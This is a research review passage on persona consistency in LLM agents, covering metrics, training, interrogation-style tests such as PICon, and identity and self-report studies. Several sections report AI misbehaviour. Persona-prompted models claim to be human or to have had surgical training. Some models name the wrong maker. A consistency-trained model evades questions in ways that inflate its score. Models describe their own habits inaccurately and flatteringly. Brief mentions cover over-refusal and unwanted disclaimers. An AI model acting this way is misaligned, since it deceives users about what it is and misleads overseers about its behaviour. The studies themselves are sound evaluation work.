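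Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of utterances that fit the persona. Line-to-line consistency is the share that conflict with none of the speaker's earlier utterances; because of the minimum, an utterance fails if it conflicts with even one of them. For Q&A consistency, the judge writes *K* = 5 multiple-choice questions about the persona, with correct answers *a*ₖ. The speaker answers them at each turn *t*, and *â*ₜₖ is its answer to question *k*.

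One of the published conversations shows the difference between the first two metrics. The persona is Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. The model playing him says that he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works for a search-and-rescue charity, then describes a rescue. The judge marks both utterances as contradictions. It accepts the next three, in which Ethan keeps talking about the charity, because they fit his love of nature and it reads each utterance without the rest of the conversation. His prompt-to-line score is therefore 3 out of 5, or 0.6, even though he never returns to his real job. His line-to-line score would probably be close to 1, because his statements about his invented life agree with each other.

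Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.992 for line-to-line consistency in open conversation but only 0.619 for prompt-to-line consistency. In longer conversations, some models' line-to-line scores rose as their prompt-to-line scores fell, possibly because the utterances that contradicted the persona agreed with each other.

#### Agreement with human raters

Thirty people rated utterances for consistency on a six-point scale, and the researchers then grouped the ratings as consistent or inconsistent. The results in the paper's text differ from those in its tables.

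| Measure | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and people, Fleiss' κ | 0.400 | 0.552 |
| People with each other, Fleiss' κ | 0.063 | 0.303 |
| Judge and people, simple agreement | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| People with each other, simple agreement | 69.2% | 72.9% |

The paper doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, the judge agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed with each other. But a κ of 0.063 would mean the raters barely agreed beyond chance, and 0.303 is still low, so their ratings are a rather uncertain standard for the judge. Agreement also varied by metric. It was 75 to 90% for prompt-to-line consistency on the three tasks, but only 50% for Q&A consistency in open conversation.

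The judge's verdicts sometimes conflict with its own explanations. In another published example, a student who likes to connect ideas across subjects scores 0.4. The judge was instructed to answer YES if an utterance contradicted the persona. Its explanations say that all five of the student's utterances fit this style, but it answered YES for three of them, which accounts for the whole loss of 0.6. If this happened often, some of the inconsistency that training appeared to remove was judge error.

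#### What training achieved

The researchers first fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 39,000 lines of generated dialogue. They then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the model can change in each step. The reward was prompt-to-line consistency. For comparison, they tried Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from a fixed set of utterances labelled as good or bad. The table shows prompt-to-line scores in new conversations.

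| Task | Original model | Fine-tuning only | KTO | PPO | Gain of PPO over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

The gains are relative. In open conversation, for example, the score rose from 0.619 to 0.981, an increase of 58.5%. Almost all of that gain came from fine-tuning, and PPO added only 0.001. For the student and the patient, fine-tuning alone had helped little or done harm, and the gains came mainly from PPO.

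The paper's summary says the method "reduces inconsistency by over 55%", but doesn't say how the researchers calculated this. If inconsistency means the share of utterances that fail the test, it fell by more than 55% on all three tasks: 95% in open conversation, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. The closest published figure is the 58.5% rise in consistency on one task. If the summary is based on rises in consistency, its claim is true only of that task.

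Playing the patient remained harder in long conversations. The trained model's score fell from 0.953 in conversations of 10 utterances to 0.877 in those of 60, though the original model's score fell further, from 0.738 to 0.571. A larger model wouldn't necessarily solve this. Without special training, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.974 in open conversation but 0.639 as a patient, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.989 and 0.459.

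The scores probably overstate the method's success, since the same metric was both the reward and the test, and the new conversations used existing personas. Training did not noticeably harm the model's general ability to follow instructions, as the model won 22.5% of comparisons on a standard test, against 22.9% before. However, another LLM judge gave the trained patient only 40% for adapting to the conversation and 35% for being informative. The paper does not include the original model's scores on these measures, so training may not be the cause of these low scores.

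Abdulhai and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. People change their minds, and a reward for sticking to the original persona may penalise a justified change. For example, an agent playing a patient who never responds to therapy would score perfectly. If a character's dog dies during a conversation, "I only have one dog now" would count against the agent because the prompt still describes a character with two dogs.

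The judge in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) has instructions meant to avoid this. It must not penalise a revision "if the dialogue clearly establishes a persistent preference change", but it fails a reply that forgets or replaces a trait without enough support. That judge assesses how an assistant uses a user's persona, but the same instruction could be added to a reward for characters. The judge would then have to read the whole conversation, which the judge that assessed Ethan did not.

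Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. Training with PPO took about ten hours on at least three high-end processors, two of them just to run the judge. *OSPD* (2026) needs neither a judge nor a larger teacher model. It uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given extra information. As in reinforcement learning, the model trains on replies it wrote itself. According to the paper, this clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, matched or beat multi-turn reinforcement learning, and slowed persona drift in dialogues of up to 60 turns.

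### Personas that defy expectations

Dialogue NLI labels unlikely combinations of statements as contradictions, so methods based on it can penalise an accurate portrayal of an unusual person, such as someone who walks two greyhounds but can't stand dogs.

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, treat incongruous answers as something to preserve. An answer is incongruous if it is rare among people with a similar backstory but still true of the person giving it. Their example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the electricity grid. A language model tends to give the activist the expected opinion instead.

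Their system, QuirkyMind, works in three steps.

1. It gives the language model the backstory as text, along with a summary of its meaning. A separate network produces the summary as a vector, and an adapter converts it into a form that the language model can read alongside the words.
2. It goes through a series of questions with known answers. One training step pulls the model's internal representation towards the person's real answer and away from the other options. The next trains the model to put that answer into words.
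3. It trains a small set of additional weights for the final task, while the original model stays fixed.

The first training step in the second stage minimises

−log [ exp(*s*(*r*)) / Σ exp(*s*(*r*′)) ]

where *r* is the real answer, the sum covers all the options *r*′, and *s* measures how close each option is to the model's representation of the person. If the activist opposes the coal phase-out, training moves the representation towards "No", however common "Yes" is among activists.

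Chu and colleagues tested the system on US survey respondents whose answers it had not trained on. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without earlier answers, with the same model after the full procedure.

| Survey topic | Prompt only | QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|
| Social issues | 25.8% | 33.9% |
| Science | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Religion | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Politics | 13.8% | 48.4% |
| Survey methodology | 27.4% | 49.1% |
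| Journalism | 24.5% | 40.0% |
| Global affairs | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Average | 28.8% | 40.7% |

The gains were uneven, and the system still got most answers wrong. The paper lists religion among the topics with the largest gains, but Llama's score on that topic fell slightly. The averages combine expected and unexpected answers, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from unusual opinions.

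Part of the gain could come from the earlier answers, which the prompted model didn't have. But they can't explain all of it, because when the researchers removed the training step that pulls the representation towards the real answer, accuracy fell back to 13.8% on politics and fell to 32.3% on global affairs.

QuirkyMind's added complexity seems unnecessary for ordinary personas. On questions based on Persona-Chat, standard fine-tuning reached 99.9% accuracy and QuirkyMind reached 97.6%. QuirkyMind's replies were more varied and more specific to each persona, but they also scored higher for exaggerated stereotypes (0.862 compared with 0.725), even though the system was designed to avoid stereotyping people.

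### Interventions during the conversation

QuirkyMind needs training, which rules it out for developers who use someone else's model. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares prompt interventions during simulated conversations, varying their timing and content. It cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the persona has less influence as other text builds up. A 100-word persona makes up half of the text after 100 words of conversation, but only 4% after 2,400.

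General reminders to stay in role weren't enough to keep Abdulhai and colleagues' models consistent with their personas. A reminder may work better if it repeats the relevant fact, such as "I have two dogs" when someone asks about pets.

The subject of a conversation affects persona consistency, as does its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how far three models' internal activity moved away from their usual assistant persona. The models stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but moved far from it when a user discussed emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. Therapy was also the least consistent setting for the two larger models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, but they describe the reverse problem, in which a model playing a depressed patient slips into the cheerful manner of an assistant.

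Very long coding sessions can cause drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on work that ran to hundreds of steps. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Shortening the accumulated text, as coding tools do when a session grows too long, didn't reliably reset them. An intervention called A-anchor brought all 23 closer to their usual assistant manner. The drift mainly affected how the models described themselves and their tone, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an anchor would stop an agent from forgetting facts in its profile.

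## Testing whether an agent contradicts itself

An agent that never mentions its pets can't contradict itself about them. A tester therefore has to get the agent talking about itself and keep track of the questions it avoids. The tester also has to choose which statements to compare, how many sessions to run, and what level of consistency to expect from a person taking the same test. These choices can change how the agents rank.

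### Free chat or directed questions

In free chat, a contradiction appears only if the conversation happens to return to the same fact. In *Addressing Inquiries about History*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let pairs of chatbots talk for up to 15 turns. When the chatbot under test named something such as a place or a date, a program asked about it. After "I would love to visit New York next year", for example, the program asked where the chatbot would like to go next year. People who checked the answers found 1.69 contradictions per conversation, compared with 0.50 in ordinary chats between students and the same chatbots. Some of the difference may come from replacing the student with another chatbot.

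The number of contradictions also depends on how much a chatbot says about itself. Plato, one of four chatbots tested, named many things and was asked 5.4 questions per conversation, while DialoGPT was asked 2.1. According to an automatic checker, Plato contradicted itself on 26% of the questions it was asked and DialoGPT on 33%. That is about 1.4 contradictions per conversation for Plato and 0.7 for DialoGPT, so a tester who counted per conversation would rank DialoGPT as more consistent. Three experts who tried to trip up the chatbots preferred Plato.

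### Pairs of statements or the whole history

A persona agent made these three statements under questioning in *PICon*:

- It gave a name as its spouse's full legal name on their marriage certificate.
- It said that the person with that name died on 26 October 2004.
- It gave the wedding date on the certificate as 27 June 2018.

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three put the wedding almost 14 years after the spouse's death. The line-to-line metric of Abdulhai and colleagues compares two utterances at a time, so it could miss the contradiction.

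He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any *N* of 3 or more, there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims that are compatible in pairs but can't all be true. The construction resembles colouring a graph so that connected points differ. Suppose a speaker has three pets, each a dog or a cat, and says of every pair that the two are different kinds of animal. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true because there are only two kinds. With four pets and three kinds, there are six such statements. Any five are compatible but all six aren't, so checking groups of three or four statements would also miss the contradiction.

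Pairwise checks also produce false alarms. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of pairs would report about 12 contradictions in a consistent speaker. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to checking every pair in a long text.

Judging all claims at once is also unreliable. In the view of He and colleagues, this approach becomes brittle as the set of claims grows, and a judge may discard more claims than necessary. Reliability also depends on the choice of judge. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), GPT-4o detected contradictory sets of spatial relations in 15% of cases, while the reasoning model o4-mini detected them in 99%. As a compromise, PICon has its judge read the whole history but decide only whether the newest answer conflicts with it.

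### One session or several

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) distinguishes stability across conversations from stability within a single conversation. An agent could claim to have two greyhounds throughout one chat and a cat throughout the next, and each chat would look consistent on its own. Another agent could start every chat with the greyhounds but forget them by turn 30, which a short test would miss.

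Asking an agent to describe itself again may not reveal a change in its behavior. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven LLMs played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 1,370 conversations of 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the models filled in a symptom questionnaire about themselves, and three LLM raters scored the conversation on the matching observer's form. Both forms run from 0 to 36. Between turns 6 and 18, models playing the high-symptom persona still described themselves as that person, with the average self-rating rising by 0.2 points, but they acted less like that person, and the observers' average rating fell by 3.5 points.

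### A fair human baseline

People are not perfectly consistent either. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans the same 88 questions twice, a few weeks apart. Agreement between their two sets of answers was 81.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for similar numbers. Most of the questions involved judgments and purchases, on which people can reasonably change their minds, so a tester should expect much better agreement on a fixed fact such as a year of birth.

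A test can allow for people's own inconsistency by dividing the agent's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their answers, as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) does. If an agent matches 70% of a person's answers and the person matches 82% of them on a second attempt, the agent scores 0.70/0.82, or about 0.85.

The right comparison also depends on what the agent is for. People answering questions about their own lives can draw on many facts that nobody has written down, while an agent may have only a short profile. Comparing the agent with these people is fair if it is meant to replace survey participants, because it has to do the same task. For an agent playing an invented character, a better baseline would be a person playing the part from the same profile, as the crowdworkers in Persona-Chat did.

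### How PICon questions an agent

*PICon* bases its method on a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked linked questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with outside facts, and asked for the same account again.

In PICon, GPT-5 first asks an agent ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, about topics such as birth year, children and education. It then asks 40 follow-up questions based on earlier answers. Its instructions are to assume that the agent's identity is fabricated, get a proper name and keep asking for details. If an agent says it works at a hospital, GPT-5 might ask which hospital, then which ward, who manages it and which bus the agent takes to work.

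During this stage, GPT-5.1 picks out claims that a web search could check, such as whether a particular university course exists. GPT-5 searches for evidence and asks the agent whether the result matches what the agent meant. At the end of the session, GPT-5 repeats the first ten questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the answers.

The search may have contributed to the contradiction about the spouse. The agent said that the dead person "is remembered in a heartfelt online tribute", which sounds as if it had accepted an obituary from the search results. A real person would know whether the obituary was their spouse's, but a model playing a married person can only guess. People rejected 18% of the claims they were asked to confirm, while the most accepting group of agents rejected 7%.

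The researchers tested ten personas from each of eight sources. One source was the commercial service Character.ai, where they chose characters based on public figures. Two groups of personas used fine-tuned models. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one of these models for consistency, and it appears in the results as "Consistent LLM". The other came from *OpenCharacter*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025).

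In the remaining five groups, Gemini 3 Flash received a persona through its prompt or retrieved text. The personas came from Toubia and colleagues' survey participants, DeepPersona, the free-form descriptions of Li, Chen and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron collection, and an earlier project called Human Simulacra.

For comparison, 63 people took the same interview about their own lives, typing their answers into a web chat. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and paid each $30. Many were Korean, and most were in their twenties, thirties or forties. The interview was in English, so some participants may have answered less fully or clearly than they would have in their first language.

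### Why avoiding questions can look like consistency

PICon's internal score combines two measures. Cooperativeness, *C*, is the share of questions that get a substantive answer. The non-contradiction rate, *N*, is the share of turns after the first substantive answer in which the agent doesn't contradict anything it said before. The score is their harmonic mean:

2*NC* / (*N* + *C*)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. Suppose an agent answers the first of 50 questions and refuses the other 49. It never contradicts itself, so *N* is 1, but *C* is 0.02. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, while the harmonic mean is 0.04.

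| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues' personas | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
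| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Five of the eight groups had a higher non-contradiction rate than people did. People came first overall because they gave more substantive answers.

A non-contradiction score can be misleading on its own. Consistent LLM scored 0.96 on non-contradiction but 0.20 on cooperativeness, because it often gave answers unrelated to the question. Its training may have encouraged this, since an irrelevant reply could earn the full reward if it didn't conflict with the persona.

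Evasion also raises the non-contradiction rate directly, because evasive turns count as free of contradiction. Per 100 turns, Consistent LLM contradicted itself in about 4 and gave a substantive answer in only about 20. If all the contradictions were in those answers, about a fifth of the answers were contradictory. The same calculation gives 7% for people. These are only rough estimates, since an irrelevant reply can also contain a contradiction.

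The order near the top of the table is uncertain. The paper's text ranks Human Simulacra first on the internal score, but its tables put Nemotron ahead. When the researchers drew new samples of personas, the group from Li, Chen and colleagues rose from 0.73 to 0.83, level with Nemotron. Nemotron's 95% interval in that check was 0.77 to 0.90, so even the gap between Nemotron and people may be small.

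Scoring agents on cooperativeness can reward them for inventing details. If a profile specifies only that the agent works at a hospital, the agent has to make up an answer to "Which ward?" or lose points. This may be why the Twin-2K-500 group answered so few questions. Its profiles contain hundreds of survey answers but probably not facts such as a manager's name.

In a smaller experiment with one persona per group, the questioner stayed on a single topic for the whole session. The Twin-2K-500 persona scored 0.88 on education but 0.18 on its current job or main activity. Some personas gave fewer substantive answers as the questions became more detailed. The Character.ai persona kept answering but contradicted itself more, so its score fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60. A tester who recorded only the combined score couldn't tell whether a persona had given fewer substantive answers or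 contradicted itself more.

### Outside facts and repeated questions

PICon's external score is also a harmonic mean of two quantities. The first is the share of turns that contain a claim the web search can check. The second is the average share of confirmed claims that the search does not refute. The table also shows how often agents gave the same answers when asked the ten opening questions again, at the end of the session or in a new one.

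| Group | External score | Same answers, same session | Same answers, new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.94 | not reported |
| Nemotron | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Li, Chen and colleagues' personas | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
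| OpenCharacter | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Character.ai scored higher than people on the external score, although the search refuted an average of 21% of its claims and only 5% of theirs. It made checkable claims in 66% of turns, compared with 51% for people, perhaps because public figures have more of their lives online. The external score therefore doesn't measure accuracy alone. The search did find some clear inventions, such as a tour company's website at an unregistered address.

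One agent changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944 when asked again in the same session. Staying consistent should be easy for an LLM in this test, because its earlier answer is still in the text it reads. People scored slightly below 1 for consistency, partly because the judge counted replies such as "I already answered that" as inconsistent.

In a new session, without the earlier answers, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.82 for the personas from Li, Chen and colleagues and from 0.95 to 0.79 for Twin-2K-500. The model may have made up a different answer when a profile didn't contain one.

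OpenCharacter's score rose from 0.14 to 0.59 in a new session, so the long interrogation seems to have caused much of its inconsistency.

The researchers then repeated the new-session test with greedy decoding, to remove randomness, and with the questions in a different order. All five groups that used Gemini improved by 0.01 to 0.05, while Consistent LLM fell to 0.15 and OpenCharacter to 0.40. Because the decoding and the question order changed at the same time, the results don't show how much each mattered.

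### Whether fine-tuning is to blame

The researchers conclude from the two fine-tuned models' low scores that fine-tuning for a persona doesn't necessarily make an agent consistent under linked questioning. The results support that claim but don't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning.

Both fine-tuned models started from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, which are older and weaker than Gemini 3 Flash. The personas differed as well. Among the five groups that used Gemini, internal scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so the personas and the way a system supplies them can affect scores substantially even with the same model. Consistent LLM's training also covered only three roles.

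PICon doesn't compare the original Llama model with its fine-tuned version on the same personas and questions, so its results can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

### Scoring one sentence at a time

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, tested personality instead of facts. They asked 12 models to play 15 types of people, such as an introvert or someone "neither extroverted nor introverted". The models answered interview questions and wrote essays and social media posts. GPT-4o then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait in question.

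They use three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of sentences whose scores fall in the range for the assigned persona.
- Internal consistency is 1 − SD/2, where SD is the standard deviation of the sentence scores in one text.
- Retest consistency compares the distributions of sentence scores when a model repeats the same task.

The main example is a pair of short essays that GPT-4o wrote in the role of someone neither extroverted nor introverted. In one, the narrator has an uneventful day with a little company and a little reading. In the other, the narrator loves brainstorming with friends, then suddenly wants to be alone. Both essays rate as neutral when each is scored as a whole. When they are scored by sentence, the first gets full marks for accuracy and internal consistency, while the second gets 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for consistency.

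This reveals swings that an average hides, but the second essay may not be out of character. Many people enjoy company in the morning and want to be alone by evening. PICon leaves personality out of its test because real people often have traits that seem to conflict. Zhang, Tan and colleagues, by contrast, argue that checking stated facts confirms only a surface profile, not the preferences that govern how someone reacts.

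The two tests therefore detect different faults. Suppose an introverted agent says it spent a quiet evening with its greyhounds, then says it spent another quiet evening alone because it has never had a pet. Both statements fit an introvert, so Shin and colleagues' method would probably give them similar scores. PICon should detect the contradiction, but it would not flag a change from shy to outgoing.

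Shin and colleagues also exclude sentences that reveal nothing about the trait. They report how many sentences remain, but the three measures don't penalize an agent for avoiding the subject. In interviews, 95% of GPT-4o's sentences remained, compared with 61% for the basic version of Llama-3-8B.

GPT-4o played socially desirable personas best. In interviews, its accuracy averaged 0.98 for personas at the high end of a trait, such as agreeable or conscientious ones, and 0.40 for neutral ones. Accuracy also fell when the task gave fewer hints about the trait, from 0.73 in interviews to 0.52 in social media posts.

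Their results include a comparison missing from PICon, between versions of the same model with and without further training. Training to follow instructions raised average accuracy from 0.41 to 0.65 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.41 to 0.58 for Mistral-7B. This training was general, not aimed at particular personas, but the gains show that fine-tuning can make a model better at staying in character.

### A short test procedure

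PICon's code is public, and a run with commercial models cost between $0.54 and $1.59 per persona. A tester can also apply the main ideas by hand:

1. Write down the agent's profile and choose the facts to test, such as its job, family and pets. Decide in advance what counts as a legitimate change, such as the death of a dog.
2. Ask ten simple questions about those facts and save the answers.
3. Ask about 40 follow-up questions, each based on an earlier answer. If the agent says "I walk my two greyhounds before my shift at the hospital", ask for the dogs' names, when the shift starts and who walks them when the agent is away. Return to some facts later in different words.
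4. Mark each answer as substantive or evasive before looking for contradictions. Note which questions the agent could answer only by inventing something.
5. Give a strong reasoning model the newest answer and the full history, and have it quote any statements that conflict. Check every contradiction it reports, along with a sample of the answers it passes.
6. Repeat the ten opening questions at the end of the session and in at least two new sessions.
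7. Put the same questions to people. Have them answer as themselves if the agent is meant to replace survey participants, or play the same profile if it is an invented character.
8. Report the share of substantive answers, the share of those that contain a contradiction, and the agreement between repeated answers as separate figures. To test the effect of fine-tuning or a new prompt, change only that and keep the profile and opening questions the same.

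## Contradictory self-descriptions and users' trust

A general assistant such as ChatGPT usually has no invented job or pets to keep consistent, but users still ask who made it, how it learned something and what it tends to do. Its answers can conflict with each other, with the facts or with its behaviour.

### Naming the wrong maker

In one conversation, the Chinese model Spark appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, and gave the user a link to OpenAI's developer site. Spark's maker, iFlytek, denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and blamed the training data. When a user asked Google's Bard in Chinese, it said that the Chinese company Baidu, not Google, had developed it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe these cases in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and tested 27 LLMs for similar errors.

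The researchers used 77 questions about topics such as a model's name, maker and abilities. Some models had apparently learned stock answers, so they reworded the questions and put them in a less expected language, such as Chinese for a model from an English-speaking country. Seven of the 27 models described themselves incorrectly, most often by naming the wrong creator. Spark made no mistakes by then, because it gave the same correct introduction in response to every question about its identity.

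Li and colleagues tested whether each confused model was a copy of the model it claimed to be by comparing how often the two used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The patterns differed, so they concluded that the models were separate and that the confused model had made up the identity it gave. This is evidence against simple rebranding, but it doesn't rule out distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. A model trained this way might learn to call itself ChatGPT without otherwise writing like ChatGPT.

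In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) raise this possibility and test 16 newer models. One LLM asked each model about its identity indirectly, for example within a story or a picture, and pressed up to three times if the answer was evasive. A second LLM judged the conversation. MiniMax-M2.5 directly stated a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, or 96% when hints and role-played answers are included. GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did.

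The rate fell between versions of the same model, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more carefully on their own identity, but didn't test this.

The indirect questions were designed to get past a model's usual answer, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials and the wrong one in 4, though none gave its exact model name. But *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named another organisation as their developer, most often OpenAI.

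The likely cause is the training text, as with the 2015 network's two jobs. Many assistants in that text say that OpenAI made them. Spark's improvement suggests that a developer can fix the error fairly easily.

### Claiming human experiences

An assistant can name its maker correctly and still say that a film made it cry. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked US crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully make various remarks. The final data, which exclude careless responses, contain ratings from 286 people for 880 short exchanges from nine sources.

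Raters thought a machine could not truthfully say about half of the profile sentences from Persona-Chat or about a third of the replies from the chatbot Blender. They thought it could truthfully say nearly all the remarks from a dataset of restaurant bookings and similar tasks. Average ratings were similar whether raters imagined a humanoid robot (3.62 out of 5) or a chatbot (3.48).

Much of the research on persona consistency uses Persona-Chat, so it trains and tests chatbots on descriptions of human lives. A chatbot that says "I walk my two greyhounds before my shift at the hospital" may be consistent with its profile, but the remark is false unless the user understands that the chatbot is playing a character.

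When acting as plain assistants, current models rarely make such claims, but assigning them a role can change this. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models four questions about their expertise, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" An LLM judge decided whether each answer acknowledged that the speaker was an AI, either directly or by describing its training.

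| Role in the prompt | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Some models in the neurosurgeon role described medical school and surgical residencies. They were following the prompt, which gave them 25 years of experience at top medical centres. The prompts differed in both the profession and how much of a career they described, so the table doesn't show that neurosurgeon is a harder role than financial advisor.

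The neurosurgeon personas acknowledged being an AI in only 3.8% of first answers. The average over all four questions was 24%, so the rate for the other three must have been about 31%. Some conversations may therefore begin with a story about surgical training and later mention that the speaker is an AI. Such a conversation contradicts itself, but the user learns that the speaker is an AI, which they would not have learned from a more consistent persona.

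*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked models outright whether they were human, which Diep had not done, and used 20 wordings of the question. Five of the six text models nearly always said they were AI when the prompt described a helpful assistant. When the prompt gave them a simple human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most said so less than half the time. When it told them not to say they were AI, every model did so less than 1.5% of the time.

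Both evasive answers and claims to be human count as failures in these figures. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and newer assistants may do better.

### Self-reports and behaviour

Assistants also describe their own habits and temperament. Checking these descriptions requires observing what the model does, because a model could call itself cautious in every conversation and still take risks.

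In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one, they chose how many cards to turn over when each card could bring a gain or a loss. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, learned that the user disagreed, and could then change their answer.

Han and colleagues found that only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, against 50% by chance. Larger models tended to do better, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, at 82%. When a prompt told models to be agreeable, their questionnaire answers changed a great deal, but in most tests they were no more likely to give in to the user. The study didn't include reasoning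 models.

A missing link of this kind isn't necessarily a contradiction. Outgoing people tend to take more risks, but a model's description of itself as outgoing isn't false just because it plays cards cautiously. The questionnaires and the expected links come from research on humans, and a model's habits may be organised differently.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asks models about things that LLMs do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. Then 151 people and several LLM judges rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour.

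The models' self-reports had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, and the 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.18 includes zero. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. A user who asks an assistant whether it tends to ramble may therefore learn something from the answer, but most of its other descriptions of its habits are poor guides to how people will perceive it.

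LLM judges can hide the gap between how models describe themselves and how people rate them. Models' self-reports of responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings. An LLM judge's agreement with a model's self-description is therefore weak evidence that users would agree.

Some self-descriptions are also flattering. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable, and contrasts this with court cases over AI errors.

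### Four ways to lose trust

These faults could reduce a user's trust for different reasons. Suppose a companion chatbot has told a user about its two greyhounds.

| Cause | What the chatbot does | Why the user might trust it less |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | It later says it has no pets | Both statements can't be true |
| Factual error | It says chocolate is safe for dogs | Its advice could do harm |
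| False claim to be human | It lets the user believe that it really walks the dogs | It has deceived the user about what it is |
| Change of personality | It was warm last week and is curt today | It no longer seems like the same companion |

A contradiction can also expose a false claim to be human. A user who hears about the chatbot's greyhounds and then reads "I'm an AI, so I have no pets" discovers both problems at once. If the user then trusts the chatbot less, we can't tell which problem mattered. A wrong memory entry about the user is different because it's a factual error that the user can recognise at once.

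Each of the four can also occur alone. A chatbot can be wrong about chocolate every time without contradicting itself. It can change its tone without saying anything false, as coding assistants sometimes do in very long sessions. None of the trust studies described below tests a change of personality.

### A survey about hypothetical faults

Li and colleagues also surveyed LLM users. They recruited 244 people through Credamo, an online survey platform, and kept 208 responses. About half of the respondents lived in Asia, and nearly two thirds were aged 18 to 30. Respondents read descriptions of faults, rather than using a faulty model, and chose which tasks they would still give to a model with each fault.

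The respondents chose 591 tasks in total before reading about any fault. The table shows how that number changed and gives the results for four kinds of task.

| Fault | All tasks | Education | General questions | Creative writing | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 3.11 is greater than 3.8 | −13.7% | −39.8% | −1.1% | −1.0% | +6.2% |
| Gives inconsistent answers to a repeated question | −28.3% | −50.4% | −26.1% | 0% | −7.7% |
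| Claims to be another model | −36.4% | −61.9% | −25.0% | −31.4% | +10.8% |
| Gives another model's link as its own | −40.6% | −64.6% | −40.2% | −28.4% | +7.7% |

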